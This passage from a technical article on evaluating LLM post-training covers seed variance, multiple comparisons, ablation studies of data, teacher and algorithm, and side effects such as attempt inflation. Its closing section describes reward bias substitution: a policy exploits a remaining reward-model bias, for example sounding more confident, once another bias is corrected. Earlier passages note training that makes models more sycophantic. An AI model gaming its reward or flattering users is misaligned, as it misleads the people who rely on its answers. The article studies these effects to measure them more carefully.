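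Pairing works even better when the lab also averages several answers per question. Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, are for typical pairs of models that solve about half of them:

| Method | Error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer each | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer each | 4 | 8 |
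| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

An ordinary standard error also leaves out the variation that comes from the choice of judge and its instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that in two applications, on safety and ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that allowed for those choices. Adding more test prompts doesn't fix this, because it reduces only the part of the error that the ordinary standard error already covers.

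### Twenty evaluations of the same model

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much scores change when only the evaluation seed changes. They ran nine reasoning models, six with 1.5 billion parameters and three with 7 billion, 20 times each on three mathematics tests. Accuracy varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and up to 13 on AMC 2023, which has 40 questions. The paper reports this as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but most of the AIME standard deviations in its main results are between 2 and 9. For R1-Distill, the standard deviation was 4.8 points on AIME 2024, 3.9 on AMC and 0.3 on the much larger MATH-500.

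The team recommends at least ten runs on small tests. Averaging ten runs cuts R1-Distill's sampling error on AIME from 4.8 points to 1.5, but it doesn't reduce the error from the choice of questions. At the model's score of 28.7%, the formula for a proportion gives a total error of 8.3 points for one run. Since variances add, and 8.3² is roughly 4.8² + 6.7², the choice of questions contributes about 6.7 points of error, which would remain after any number of runs. Researchers who treat 32 answers to each of 30 questions as 960 independent results will report an error of about 1.6 points, far below the true error.

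The paper also argues that the gains of most models trained from R1-Distill fall within the spread of R1-Distill's own runs. That standard is too strict, because single runs vary much more than averages of ten runs. DeepScaleR's lead of 8.3 points has a sampling error of about 2.6, and the paper accepts it as a real improvement. Open-RS3's lead of 1.0 point has a sampling error of 2.1 and could easily be due to chance.

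In the temperature and top-p experiments described earlier, the team held top-p at 0.9 while varying temperature, and temperature at 0.8 while varying top-p. They averaged over ten seeds on AIME and AMC and three on MATH-500, so most of the shift in scores, up to 15 points for temperature and 8 for top-p, came from the settings. Higher temperatures raised peak accuracy but made scores less stable, while higher top-p improved accuracy without reducing stability. Hardware also affected scores, with one Open-RS model's average on AIME varying by up to 8 points across five computing clusters.

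Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because it changes the model's behavior and can turn sampling noise into variance between questions. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across true-or-false questions. At temperature 0, it gets every question where that chance is above one half right and every other question wrong. Repeated runs now agree, but the variance between questions has tripled from 1/12 to 1/4, and averaging more runs can't remove it.

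### Training the same recipe again

Neither 2.4 nor 1.7 points includes the training seed. Those errors describe two particular policies. They can show that the policy trained with L would probably win on other prompts too, but a claim about L itself is a claim about what would happen if the lab trained both policies again. Suppose the seed alone moves each win rate with a standard deviation of 2 points. The error of the paired difference then rises from 1.7 to

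$$\sqrt{1.7^2+2^2+2^2} = 3.3 \text{ points}$$

and L's 6 points no longer reach twice their error. With five seeds for each policy, the error falls to about 2.1 and the gain stands out again.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) found that changing the seed moved an accuracy score more than any change of data or recipe it had measured. Kirouane and Petrocheilos were fine-tuning models to reason in Greek and had spent several weeks building new datasets, but the score hardly moved. They then trained one recipe three times, changing only the seed, which set the data order and the starting values of the added weights. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a spread of 7.7 points. The usual error bar for their 1,000-question test was ±3.4 points. The low run also failed to give its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, against 10% and 3% for the others,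 so the problem may be an occasional bad run rather than steady variation.

To detect a true difference $\Delta$ when scores vary between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$, each recipe needs about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96+z)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs, where *z* is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting it and 1.28 for a 90% chance. With their standard deviation of 4.4 points, Kirouane and Petrocheilos needed about 11 runs per recipe to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, with a 90% chance of success. They couldn't afford that. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, works with a standard deviation of 5 points and arrives at 16 seeds for a gain of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and about 99 for 2 points.

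Results from other pipelines vary much less between seeds. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trains models to write code, the standard deviation over three seeds was below 0.5 points at 32 billion parameters and about 0.7 to 1.0 at 7 billion. A lab therefore has to measure its own seed variance before it can say how many runs it needs.

Extra seeds can also show which part of a result is solid. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares a new method, Cue-GRPO, with GRPO on AIME problems:

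| Seed | Pass@1, Cue-GRPO and GRPO | Pass@256, Cue-GRPO and GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 42 (main experiment) | 8.6 and 7.6 | 52.2 and 47.8 |
| 7 | 8.3 and 8.4 | 46.7 and 43.3 |
| 123 | 8.2 and 8.7 | 46.7 and 44.4 |

The 1-point lead at pass@1 in the main experiment disappears with the other seeds. The lead at pass@256 holds with all three seeds, though it is largest in the main experiment.

### Three seeds and one identical score

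Repeating a training run with different seeds measures seed variance only if the seed reaches the parts of the program that use it. Li built a framework called OXRL to compare post-training methods and trained most of them with several seeds. DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored exactly 51.18% on the GSM8K mathematics test with all three seeds. The data sampler, which shuffles the training examples, used a default seed of 0 because the framework never passed it another. Every run started from the same weights and saw the same data in the same order, so every run produced the same model.

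Li fixed the fault and retrained five methods with three working seeds each. DPO now scored 49.58, 49.43 and 48.22, all below the original figure. SimPO fell from 43.44 to an average of 38.67. The five methods kept their order, but IPO's lead over DPO grew from 1.2 points to 3.2. On a 3-billion-parameter model, two DPO runs scored 16.45 and 12.43. Li reports a standard deviation of 2.01 for that pair, but the usual sample formula, which corrects for having so few runs, gives 2.84.

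The fault also affects the study's largest experiment, which trained 20 variants of DPO with five seeds each. For 12 of the variants, all five seeds ended with the same training loss. Yet the results list a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points for every variant. Identical training and deterministic decoding should have produced identical scores, so it is unclear what those standard deviations measure.

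If the standard deviation is exactly zero, a lab should look for this kind of fault. It can catch the fault within minutes by starting two runs with different seeds and checking that they receive different batches of data.

### Testing many variants

A difference is conventionally significant if its p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least that large when there is no real effect, is below 5%. Li compared 19 variants with ordinary DPO. If no variant truly differed from DPO and the tests were independent, there would be a 62% chance of at least one significant result.

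The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. Li's threshold became 0.05/19, or 0.26%. The best variant, ORPO, beat DPO by 4.12 points with a p-value of 1.3%, which would have been significant in a single comparison but was not after correction. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was 11.5 points worse.

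If the lab in the running example tests four claims about D and L, its threshold is 1.25%. L's gain on D just misses that threshold in the unpaired comparison, with a p-value of about 1.4%, but meets it in the paired one, with a p-value of about 0.05%. Pairing can thus make up for the stricter threshold. Ranking several models requires more comparisons, with 15 pairs for six models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends using both pairing and a stricter threshold in this case, and fits one statistical model to all the scores.

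### Reporting the best of many

A Bonferroni correction adjusts p-values but not the size of a gain that researchers chose because it was large. Suppose ten settings for L are equally good, and chance moves their scores independently with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will on average be 3.1 points above the true value, half of L's reported gain. If the lab picked the setting using other prompts and ran only the winner on AlpacaEval, the AlpacaEval score isn't inflated in this way.

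Choosing the best of many results can distort public rankings too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test models privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. The best of 27 equally good variants would score about two standard deviations too high on average. The paper recommends that the site publish every score, with no option to withdraw one.

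Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a correction called SIREN for researchers who search over many prompts or programs. It works in five steps:

1. Finish the search and freeze a shortlist of candidates.
2. Take test questions that the search never used and split them at random into two parts.
3. Use one part to give each candidate a weight, with higher weights for higher scores.
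4. Average the candidates' scores on the other part, using those weights.
5. Repeat with new splits, average the results, and estimate the error by randomly reweighting the questions.

The comparison covered 176 cases, spanning 11 models, two subjects, two search methods and four search budgets. Reporting the winner's score overstated the reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and search method. It got the direction of the change from the default prompt right in only 109 cases, compared with 167 for SIREN.

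Much of that gap arises because the reference value is close to the average of the whole shortlist, while most labs would deploy the best candidate. The reference follows SIREN's weighting rule, which at the study's setting gives a candidate that scores 10 points higher only about 11% more weight. Another method in the same study gives a fairer estimate of the inflation. It picks the best candidate on one half of the questions and scores it on the other half, over ten splits. Its figures were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the winner's score.

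The study covers prompts and programs, but a lab can use the same half-and-half method for checkpoints it has already trained. It can also report results under more than one rule for choosing a checkpoint. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports 18 training runs this way, using both the checkpoint with the best validation score and the last one. Its main finding, that training with a limited reasoning budget helps at low budgets and hurts at high ones, appears in all 18 runs under either rule.

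### When a difference is not significant

Li's data don't support the conclusion that changes to the DPO loss bring negligible gains. Li reasons that no variant beat DPO significantly, but the 95% interval for ORPO's gain, without correction for the number of tests, runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points. With DPO's reported standard deviation of 2.27, detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 81 seeds per variant by the formula above, whereas Li says five are enough.

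*QLPO* (2026) presents a method for shortening a model's reasoning. Over three seeds, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 69.0 in accuracy with QLPO and 68.7 with GRPO, while its answers became 27% shorter. The accuracy difference isn't significant, but its confidence interval runs only from about −0.7 to 1.3 points, so QLPO is unlikely to have lowered accuracy on those benchmarks by more than a point.

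To show that two methods are practically equal, researchers must decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then show that the true difference is probably smaller. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such bounds in advance. It also compares two samples from the same model to check that its method finds no difference where none exists.

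In the running example, the paired interval for L's effect at equal length runs from about −1.8 to 5.0 points, so the lab can't tell whether L improves answers of the same length or only lengthens them. If the lab treats differences under 2 points as too small to matter, the usual equivalence test requires the whole 90% interval to lie between −2 and 2. With a standard error of 1.7 points, that interval extends 2.8 points to each side, so the test would fail even if the measured difference were zero. The lab would need about twice as many prompts to have any chance of passing. It would also need several seeds for each policy for the result to apply to L and not just to the two trained models.

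## What controlled comparisons credit: data, teacher model, algorithm or scale

Even if the lab in the running example divides its 12 points correctly, the result applies only to D and L. Three larger studies asked which parts of a pipeline usually matter most. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) credited the model that writes the SFT answers. Ivison and colleagues credited preference data, then the algorithm. Li ranked model size far above everything else. These answers conflict less than they seem to, because the studies changed different parts of the pipeline, and some parts much more than others.

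### A stronger teacher instead of AI feedback

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a language model instead of people to label preferences. By early 2024, several popular open models had improved a lot when their developers added this step after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Sharma and colleagues noticed that the answers used for SFT usually came from GPT-3.5, while the feedback came from the stronger GPT-4. The feedback step therefore introduced a stronger model as well as a different kind of training.

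In these experiments, the teacher wrote the SFT answers, the critic chose between pairs of answers for training, and the evaluator judged the finished model on test prompts. The critic and the evaluator were always the same model, with the same instructions.

Every pipeline used the same 46,000 or so single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a public set of chatbot conversations. The feedback pipeline split them:

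1. Train the base model on the teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts.
2. For each of the other prompts, pair an answer from this SFT model with one from the teacher, and have the critic choose.
3. Train on the resulting pairs with DPO.

The SFT-only pipeline used the teacher's answers to all the prompts. The feedback pipeline had far fewer SFT examples, but this probably did little harm, since Llama 7B barely improved when its SFT data grew from 10% of the prompts to 100%.

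When GPT-3.5 wrote the training answers and GPT-4 gave feedback, adding the feedback substantially raised the AlpacaEval win rate for every base model except Llama 7B, in some cases by over 10 points. But base models trained on GPT-4's answers without any feedback matched or beat the ones trained with GPT-3.5 answers and GPT-4 feedback. Adding GPT-4 feedback to GPT-4 answers brought little or no benefit over SFT alone. The team found much the same with Claude in place of GPT-4.

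Sharma and colleagues conclude that the gains from feedback were "virtually entirely" due to the weaker teacher. "Negative interaction" is a more accurate description, because feedback and a better teacher are close substitutes. Feedback did improve the models trained on GPT-3.5's answers, and a lab with only those answers would still want it, but a better teacher could supply most of the same improvement.

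The lab in the running example can do a similar run by training its SFT model, which wins 25% of comparisons, on only the preferred answers in D. If the resulting model won 34%, compared with 36% after DPO, imitation alone could produce 9 of the 11 points DPO gained.

Imitation needs good answers, though. UltraFeedback is a preference dataset with answers from many models, some of them weak. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, a Llama 3 8B model trained with SFT on UltraFeedback's preferred answers won 1.7% of AlpacaEval comparisons. A different SFT model won 10.2%, and training it with DPO on UltraFeedback raised that to 16.8%.

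### Does the evaluator favor its own student?

Sharma and colleagues expected using GPT-4 as the judge to favor the feedback pipeline, which trains directly on GPT-4's preferences. But GPT-4 also judged models that had learned from its own answers. Li, Sun and colleagues later studied preference leakage, a judge's bias toward students trained on a related model's output. They found much more of it when the student imitated that model's answers than when it learned from the model's choices between answers. If GPT-4 has this bias, the decisive run overstates how much the stronger teacher contributed. The Claude experiments have the same weakness, because Claude wrote the training answers, supplied the feedback and judged the results. Having an unrelated judge rescore the stored answers could settle whether this bias affected the comparisons.

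Tuning may have helped SFT too. The team tried three learning rates for SFT and used one fixed rate for DPO.

They attribute the result to weak models rarely producing answers good enough to reinforce. They illustrate this with a simulated choice among 100 possible answers, where the teacher's answers centered on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. Imitating the teacher earned a higher average reward than learning from comparisons between the student's own answers, even though the true reward decided every comparison. This explanation fits the usual form of RLAIF better than it fits their own experiments, where one answer in each pair came from the teacher.

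They also swapped preference data between two models, which gives a complete two-by-two comparison:

| Model trained with DPO | Answers from Llama 7B | Answers from Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the model adds 23.5 points in either column, and changing the source of the answers adds 2.6 in either row, about one standard error. The team suggests that how well a model learns from preferences depends on the base model. The table alone can't show this, because it has no scores from before DPO, when Mistral may already have been well ahead.

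In their discussion, Sharma and colleagues limit the claim to AI feedback. People can often recognize an excellent answer that they would find hard to write, so human preferences can contain information that human-written answers lack, whereas GPT-4 can write the better answer itself.

### Four components in turn on a 13B model

Ivison and colleagues started from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model, and changed the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the policy-training prompts in turn. They scored each model on 11 benchmarks in six categories and averaged the categories. Their best results at each step form a sequence:

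| Pipeline | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 56.8 | |
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +4.2 |
| PPO on UltraFeedback, 13B reward model | 62.2 | +1.2 |
| The same with a 70B reward model | 62.8 | +0.6 |
| The same with more mathematics and coding prompts | 62.4 | −0.4 |

The study ranks the components in the same order, with data first. However, the first step compares DPO on good data against no preference training. Compared with DPO on HH-RLHF, which scored 58.1, UltraFeedback adds only 2.9 points. Compared with the worst dataset tested, it adds 9.5, mostly because that dataset damaged safety. The study tested 14 datasets but only two algorithms, and the best and worst of 14 options tend to be further apart than two options. Data may well matter most, but this comparison was likely to show that even if it didn't.

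Half of the 4.2-point gain comes from TruthfulQA, the only benchmark in the truthfulness category, where the score rose by 12.7 points. Instruction following rose by 8.6 points and accounts for another third, while factual knowledge hardly changed.

Two smaller experiments tested what makes preference data good. UltraFeedback rates each answer on several aspects and overall. Choosing the preferred answer by the average aspect rating gave 61.0, compared with 60.3 for the overall score. The team also built three subsets of 10,000 prompts, with answers from only strong, only middling or only weak models. DPO on these scored 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, so the strength of the models that wrote the answers made little difference. This need not contradict Sharma and colleagues, because SFT trains a model to copy the answers it is given, while DPO trains it on the contrast between two answers.

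### Where the effects depend on each other

Ivison and colleagues trained models with both PPO and DPO on five datasets. PPO did better on all five, by 0.7 points on average. It was better at coding (by 2.9 points) and reasoning (by 1.3) but worse on truthfulness (by 2.5). PPO also took much more compute. A run on UltraFeedback took about three days, compared with nine hours for DPO, and the team did not give DPO a matching budget.

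PPO's advantage over DPO varied with the data, from 0.1 points on HH-RLHF to 1.2 on UltraFeedback. Switching from HH-RLHF to UltraFeedback added 3.2 points with DPO and 4.3 with PPO. The 1.1-point difference between those gains is the interaction between data and algorithm, and it is larger than PPO's average advantage.

The reward models show a stronger interaction. The team trained them at two sizes, on UltraFeedback alone and on a larger mix of datasets, and used each one to train a policy with PPO:

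| Reward model | Average, UltraFeedback | Average, mix | GSM8K, UltraFeedback | GSM8K, mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | 62.2 | 61.6 | 53.0 | 51.0 |
| 70B | 62.8 | 61.8 | 58.0 | 51.5 |

The larger reward model added 5 points on the GSM8K mathematics test when trained on UltraFeedback, but only 0.5 when trained on the mix. A higher reward model score also did not reliably predict a better policy. The 13B model trained on the mix had the highest RewardBench score of the four, 79.8, but produced the policy with the lowest average.

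The 70B runs also used a weaker KL penalty, with β at 0.0325 instead of 0.05. The team had found that this change helped only the larger reward models. Giving each reward model a suitable setting is fair, but the result then combines the effects of size and penalty.

The effect of the prompts depended on the base model. Adding mathematics and coding prompts lowered the 13B model's average score by 0.4 points. In the same comparison with a Llama 3 8B model, the average fell by 6.9 points, and the reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6. Prompts chosen to match a particular test could improve results on it a lot. With the 70B reward models and prompts from GSM8K's training set, the best policy reached 62% on GSM8K, compared with 46% for the SFT model.

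Changing components in turn leaves many combinations untested. For example, the study doesn't show whether a 70B reward model would help on HH-RLHF, or whether the 14 datasets would rank in the same order under PPO. The smaller effects could also be due to chance, since the team reports no repeated runs with different seeds. A separate comparison of training speeds lists a score of 61.7 for a set-up described as the same one that scored 62.2 in the main results. If those were two runs of one recipe, they differed by 0.5 points, nearly as much as the 0.6 points credited to the larger reward model.

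### A ranking that changes with model size

Li compared eight algorithms on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of four sizes. The main results are accuracies on GSM8K. SGRPO is a version of GRPO that works on individual tokens, and IPO, KTO and SimPO are alternatives to DPO:

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
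| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

SGRPO did best at 1.5 billion parameters, but Li did not run it on the two larger models. Among the other methods, SimPO came last at the three smaller sizes and first at 7 billion, where SFT barely improved on the untrained model.

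Li uses these runs and a separate test of 20 DPO variants to estimate how much each choice matters: about 50 points for model size, 10 for the type of training, 9 for learning from fresh samples instead of stored answers, and 1 for the loss function. The estimate for the loss function is hard to reconcile with the data. DPO, IPO and KTO differ by 3.2 points at 1.5 billion parameters, and SimPO leads KTO by 5.6 points at 7 billion. The 20 variants range from 38.2% to 53.9%. None of the 19 alternatives significantly beat ordinary DPO, but, as explained earlier, this doesn't mean their effects are negligible.

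The loss mattered even more within reinforcement learning. GSPO and CISPO, two other variants of GRPO, scored 39.6% and 5.2% at 1.5 billion parameters, against 58.0% for SGRPO. Li reasonably treats the CISPO result as a failed run, but an estimate of 1 point for the effect of the loss function leaves out the cases where it made the largest difference.

### Strict and flexible answer formats

The 3B model scored 10.7% before training, lower than the 0.5B model, because the main results count an answer only if it appears in the required format. A more flexible extractor gave the same 3B model 62.9%. Li reports both kinds of score for some of the trained models (the 3B figures come from before the seed fault was fixed):

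| Method | 3B strict | 3B flexible | 7B strict | 7B flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.7 | 62.9 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | – | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | – | – | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

At 3 billion parameters, SFT raises the model's score by 7 points under strict scoring but lowers it by 19 under flexible scoring. Under flexible scoring, all three methods made the model much worse. At 7 billion, flexible scoring ranks DPO first and SimPO fourth of five. SFT still ranks last, although it led the same five methods at 1.5 billion under both kinds of scoring, so part of the reversal remains.

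The flexible extractor also makes errors. It gives SimPO's 7B model a lower score than the strict extractor does, so it must sometimes have picked the wrong number from the text. The ranking would be better if the extractor accepted a correctly marked answer first and searched the rest of the text only when there was none.

Li acknowledges that formatting contributes to the reversal and suggests that SimPO teaches it unusually well. That may be true, but a lab that can fix the format with a better prompt or extractor has less reason to choose SimPO.

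### One learning rate and an unusual SimPO

Li used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for every algorithm at every size. This keeps the runs alike but can favor whichever method suits that rate. Even for a single method, the best rate can vary between models of similar size. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* found that its method worked best at 10⁻⁶ on Llama 3 8B and at 2 × 10⁻⁷ on Mistral 7B.

SimPO's other settings are a bigger concern. Its loss for a pair of answers is

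$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}\right]-\gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer and γ is a target margin. The bracket is the difference in average log-probability per token. It has to reach γ/β before the loss treats the preferred answer as far enough ahead.

Li lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, so the bracket has to reach γ/β = 5, which means tokens in the preferred answer must be about 148 times as probable, on average, as those in the rejected one. Dutulescu and colleagues took β = 10 and γ/β = 0.3 from SimPO's official implementation, which requires a ratio of only 1.35. With Li's settings, the loss keeps widening the gap between the two answers' probabilities well beyond the point where its effect would weaken under the official settings.

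Li writes that the 20 DPO variants used their published defaults, but the values listed for SimPO differ from its defaults. If the listed values are right, SimPO's poor results on small models are weak evidence of how it performs with its developers' recommended settings. The listed settings don't explain why SimPO did so well with the same values at 7 billion parameters.

SFT and the preference methods also differed in their data, not only in their loss. SFT trained on GSM8K's reference solutions, while the preference pairs came from the model's own answers. This could help explain the reversal in the way Sharma and colleagues would predict. The reference solutions may be much better than anything a 1.5B model writes, but a model that already solves 76% of the test problems may have little to learn from them. To check this, a lab could run SFT on the model's own correct answers at each size.

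### The missing 7B run and the narrow task

Li has no fully fine-tuned 7B model to compare with the LoRA runs, and relies on LoRA having made almost no difference at 3 billion parameters. But the strict scores in that check were between 7% and 18%, and most of the failures were in formatting. SimPO also scored exactly 6.90% both with and without LoRA, which is suspicious. The evidence therefore links the reversal only to the combination of a larger model and LoRA.

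Results from other models suggest that SimPO's lead isn't general. When Dutulescu and colleagues fully fine-tuned a 7B Olmo 3 model, SimPO, IPO and KTO all averaged slightly below DPO. These results support Li's conclusion that well-known alternatives often fail to beat DPO, but not that SimPO is the best choice at this size.

Factors other than size can also reverse the order. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* compared released 8B models on AlpacaEval. DPO beat SimPO by 16.8% to 14.0% when both started from an SFT model, but lost by 20.3% to 22.7% when both started from Llama 3 Instruct. The training data also differed between the two settings, so either the data or the starting model could be responsible.

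All of Li's training used GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. On the harder MATH test, the scores of five methods at 1.5 billion parameters spanned only 0.54 points. Li describes the new ranking as another reversal, but a single score on 5,000 problems has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the ranking could easily be chance. On three tests of general reasoning, the spread was 0.47 points. The conclusion that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the trained task is plausible for training this narrow. The results are much weaker evidence about training on broad preference data, where Ivison and colleagues saw PPO and DPO differ on coding, reasoning and truthfulness.

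The 50-point estimate for model size has the same limits. It comes from comparing models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on one arithmetic test, so a lab choosing between a 7B and an 8B model shouldn't expect a difference close to that. The prompts also differed, with no solved examples for the 0.5B models and eight for the 1.5B and 7B models.

### Stage-by-stage gains in open pipelines

Reports on complete open pipelines generally find that several stages contribute. The Olmo 3 and OpenGame reports record gains at every stage, but each gain depends on the stages before it, so neither can show which kind of stage matters most.

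A stage's contribution also depends on how well the developers tuned it. In the GAW-PO experiments described earlier, Dutulescu and colleagues started from the public SFT version of Olmo 3 7B and used about 80% of the preference data from Olmo 3's own DPO stage. The result ranged from an 8-point gain to a collapse, depending on the loss and β. Someone ranking the stages of this pipeline could therefore have found that preference training helped a lot, helped very little or did serious harm, even with the same starting model and data.

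## Reporting side effects, including biases moved by a correction

A component rarely changes only the score its developers report. If D teaches the policy to please people, the policy may win more comparisons and also agree more readily with users who are wrong. A lab that measures only the win rate would credit D with an improvement, although D had partly traded away the policy's willingness to correct users.

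An average can hide a gain in one category and a loss in another. When Ivison and colleagues trained their 13B model with DPO on SHP-2, a preference dataset taken from the web, the average over six categories rose only from 56.8 to 56.9, but truthfulness rose by 5.6 points and coding fell by 4.8. Training on data from StackExchange raised the average by one point, although coding fell by 5.5.

A paper that reports only a few tests can show a gain and hide a much larger loss. Training on the 2024 Chatbot Arena data raised the instruction-following score from 44.2 to 50.7 but cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. The full table shows this loss, and the overall average also fell, to 51.5, but a paper about chat quality might have reported only the 6.5-point gain. Ivison and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena's volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers. Instruction following can improve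 without the safety loss, since training on UltraFeedback raised the instruction-following score to 52.8 and left safety at 91.9.

Side effects can also change which algorithm scores higher. On the 2023 Chatbot Arena data, safety fell to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. PPO's average on this dataset was 1.2 points higher than DPO's, but it would have been 0.9 points lower without the safety category. Across all five datasets, PPO scored 2.3 points higher than DPO on safety, and this dataset accounts for the whole difference.

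### What to measure beside the headline score

| Trait | One way to measure it | How a gain can hide a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and abstention | Share of questions left unanswered, and of harmful and harmless requests refused | The model answers more questions by guessing |
| Calibration | Gap between stated confidence and accuracy | Confident wording earns a higher reward |
| Factual accuracy | Open questions with known answers | Multiple-choice scores stay level |
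| Sycophancy | How often the model drops a correct answer when the user doubts it | Users give agreement high ratings |
| Instruction following | Constraints that a program can check, including kinds absent from training | The model learns only the constraints it practised |
| Safety | Tests with toxic text and harmful requests | Annotators preferred the more toxic answers |
| Diversity | Whether the model can take either side of a disagreement when asked | The usual answers look reliably good |
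| General ability | Knowledge, mathematics and coding tests | A gain in truthfulness offsets a loss in coding |

Reasoning models need particular care with instruction following and safety. Tu and colleagues cite studies in which training on long reasoning made models worse at following a required format, especially in long answers. Other studies found that longer reasoning gave attackers more openings and exposed more private information. The exposure is greatest when users can read the reasoning.

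### Attempt inflation

A model that stops declining questions will usually get more of them right, even if it has learned no new facts. Tu and colleagues call this attempt inflation. They tested three families of models on factual questions and counted a question as unanswered when they could extract no answer from the text. To separate knowledge from willingness to answer, they calculated accuracy only on shared questions, those that the models under comparison had all attempted:

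| Model | Unanswered | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| 14B, SFT on reasoning | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| 14B, reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| 32B, SFT on reasoning | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| 32B, reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
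| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered, and its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning left 63, while accuracy on shared questions stayed near 17%. Reinforcement learning may have contributed little to this drop, because the model trained with SFT alone left 76 unanswered. Part of the drop may also come from a change of format, since an answer that the extractor can't read counts as unanswered.

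DeepSeek-R1 also attempted far more questions than DeepSeek-V3, but its accuracy was 7.1 points higher on the questions both models attempted. Attempting more questions can't explain that part of its gain. R1's accuracy was modest on the questions that only it attempted.

The last column is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

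$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, both 32B models in the comparison above were about 77% confident on average and correct about 17% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's average confidence would be 66%, compared with 77% for V3, so R1's calibration improved partly because its accuracy was higher and partly because its confidence was lower.

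In the running example, suppose the lab asks its policies 1,000 factual questions. The old pipeline gets 312 right and 448 wrong and leaves 240 unanswered. After training on D with the old DPO loss, the policy gets 334 right and 576 wrong and leaves 90 unanswered. Accuracy over all questions rises from 31.2% to 33.4%, but accuracy over attempted questions falls from 41.1% to 36.7%, so the lab could report a gain or a loss depending on which measure it uses. D has added 22 right answers and 128 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than about a sixth as much harm as a right answer does good.

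Tu and colleagues recommend reporting every accuracy score with the share of questions left unanswered, accuracy on the questions that both models attempted, and a measure of calibration. Accuracy on shared questions compares the two models fairly, but it is a poor estimate of how either will do on the other questions, since a cautious model probably attempts the easier ones.

### How a correction can move a bias

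Researchers often respond to a side effect by correcting the reward. Suppose a reward model favors both long answers and confident ones, and a lab subtracts the credit for length. The policy can still earn a higher reward by sounding more confident, which it can do in fewer words by leaving out qualifications. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) is named after this problem, in which removing one bias from the reward leads training to exploit another.

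They describe a typical correction as a regression. Let $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ measure traits of an answer, such as length and confidence. On a fixed set of prompts and answers, the audit set, researchers estimate the weight $g_i$ that the reward $\tilde R$ gives to each trait, then subtract the part due to the one they want to remove:

$$\tilde R'(x,y) = \tilde R(x,y) - g_1\,\phi_1(x,y)$$

On the audit set, the weight on length is now exactly zero and the other weights haven't changed, so the correction passes this check by construction. During training, however, the policy writes new answers, in which length, confidence and quality may be related differently.

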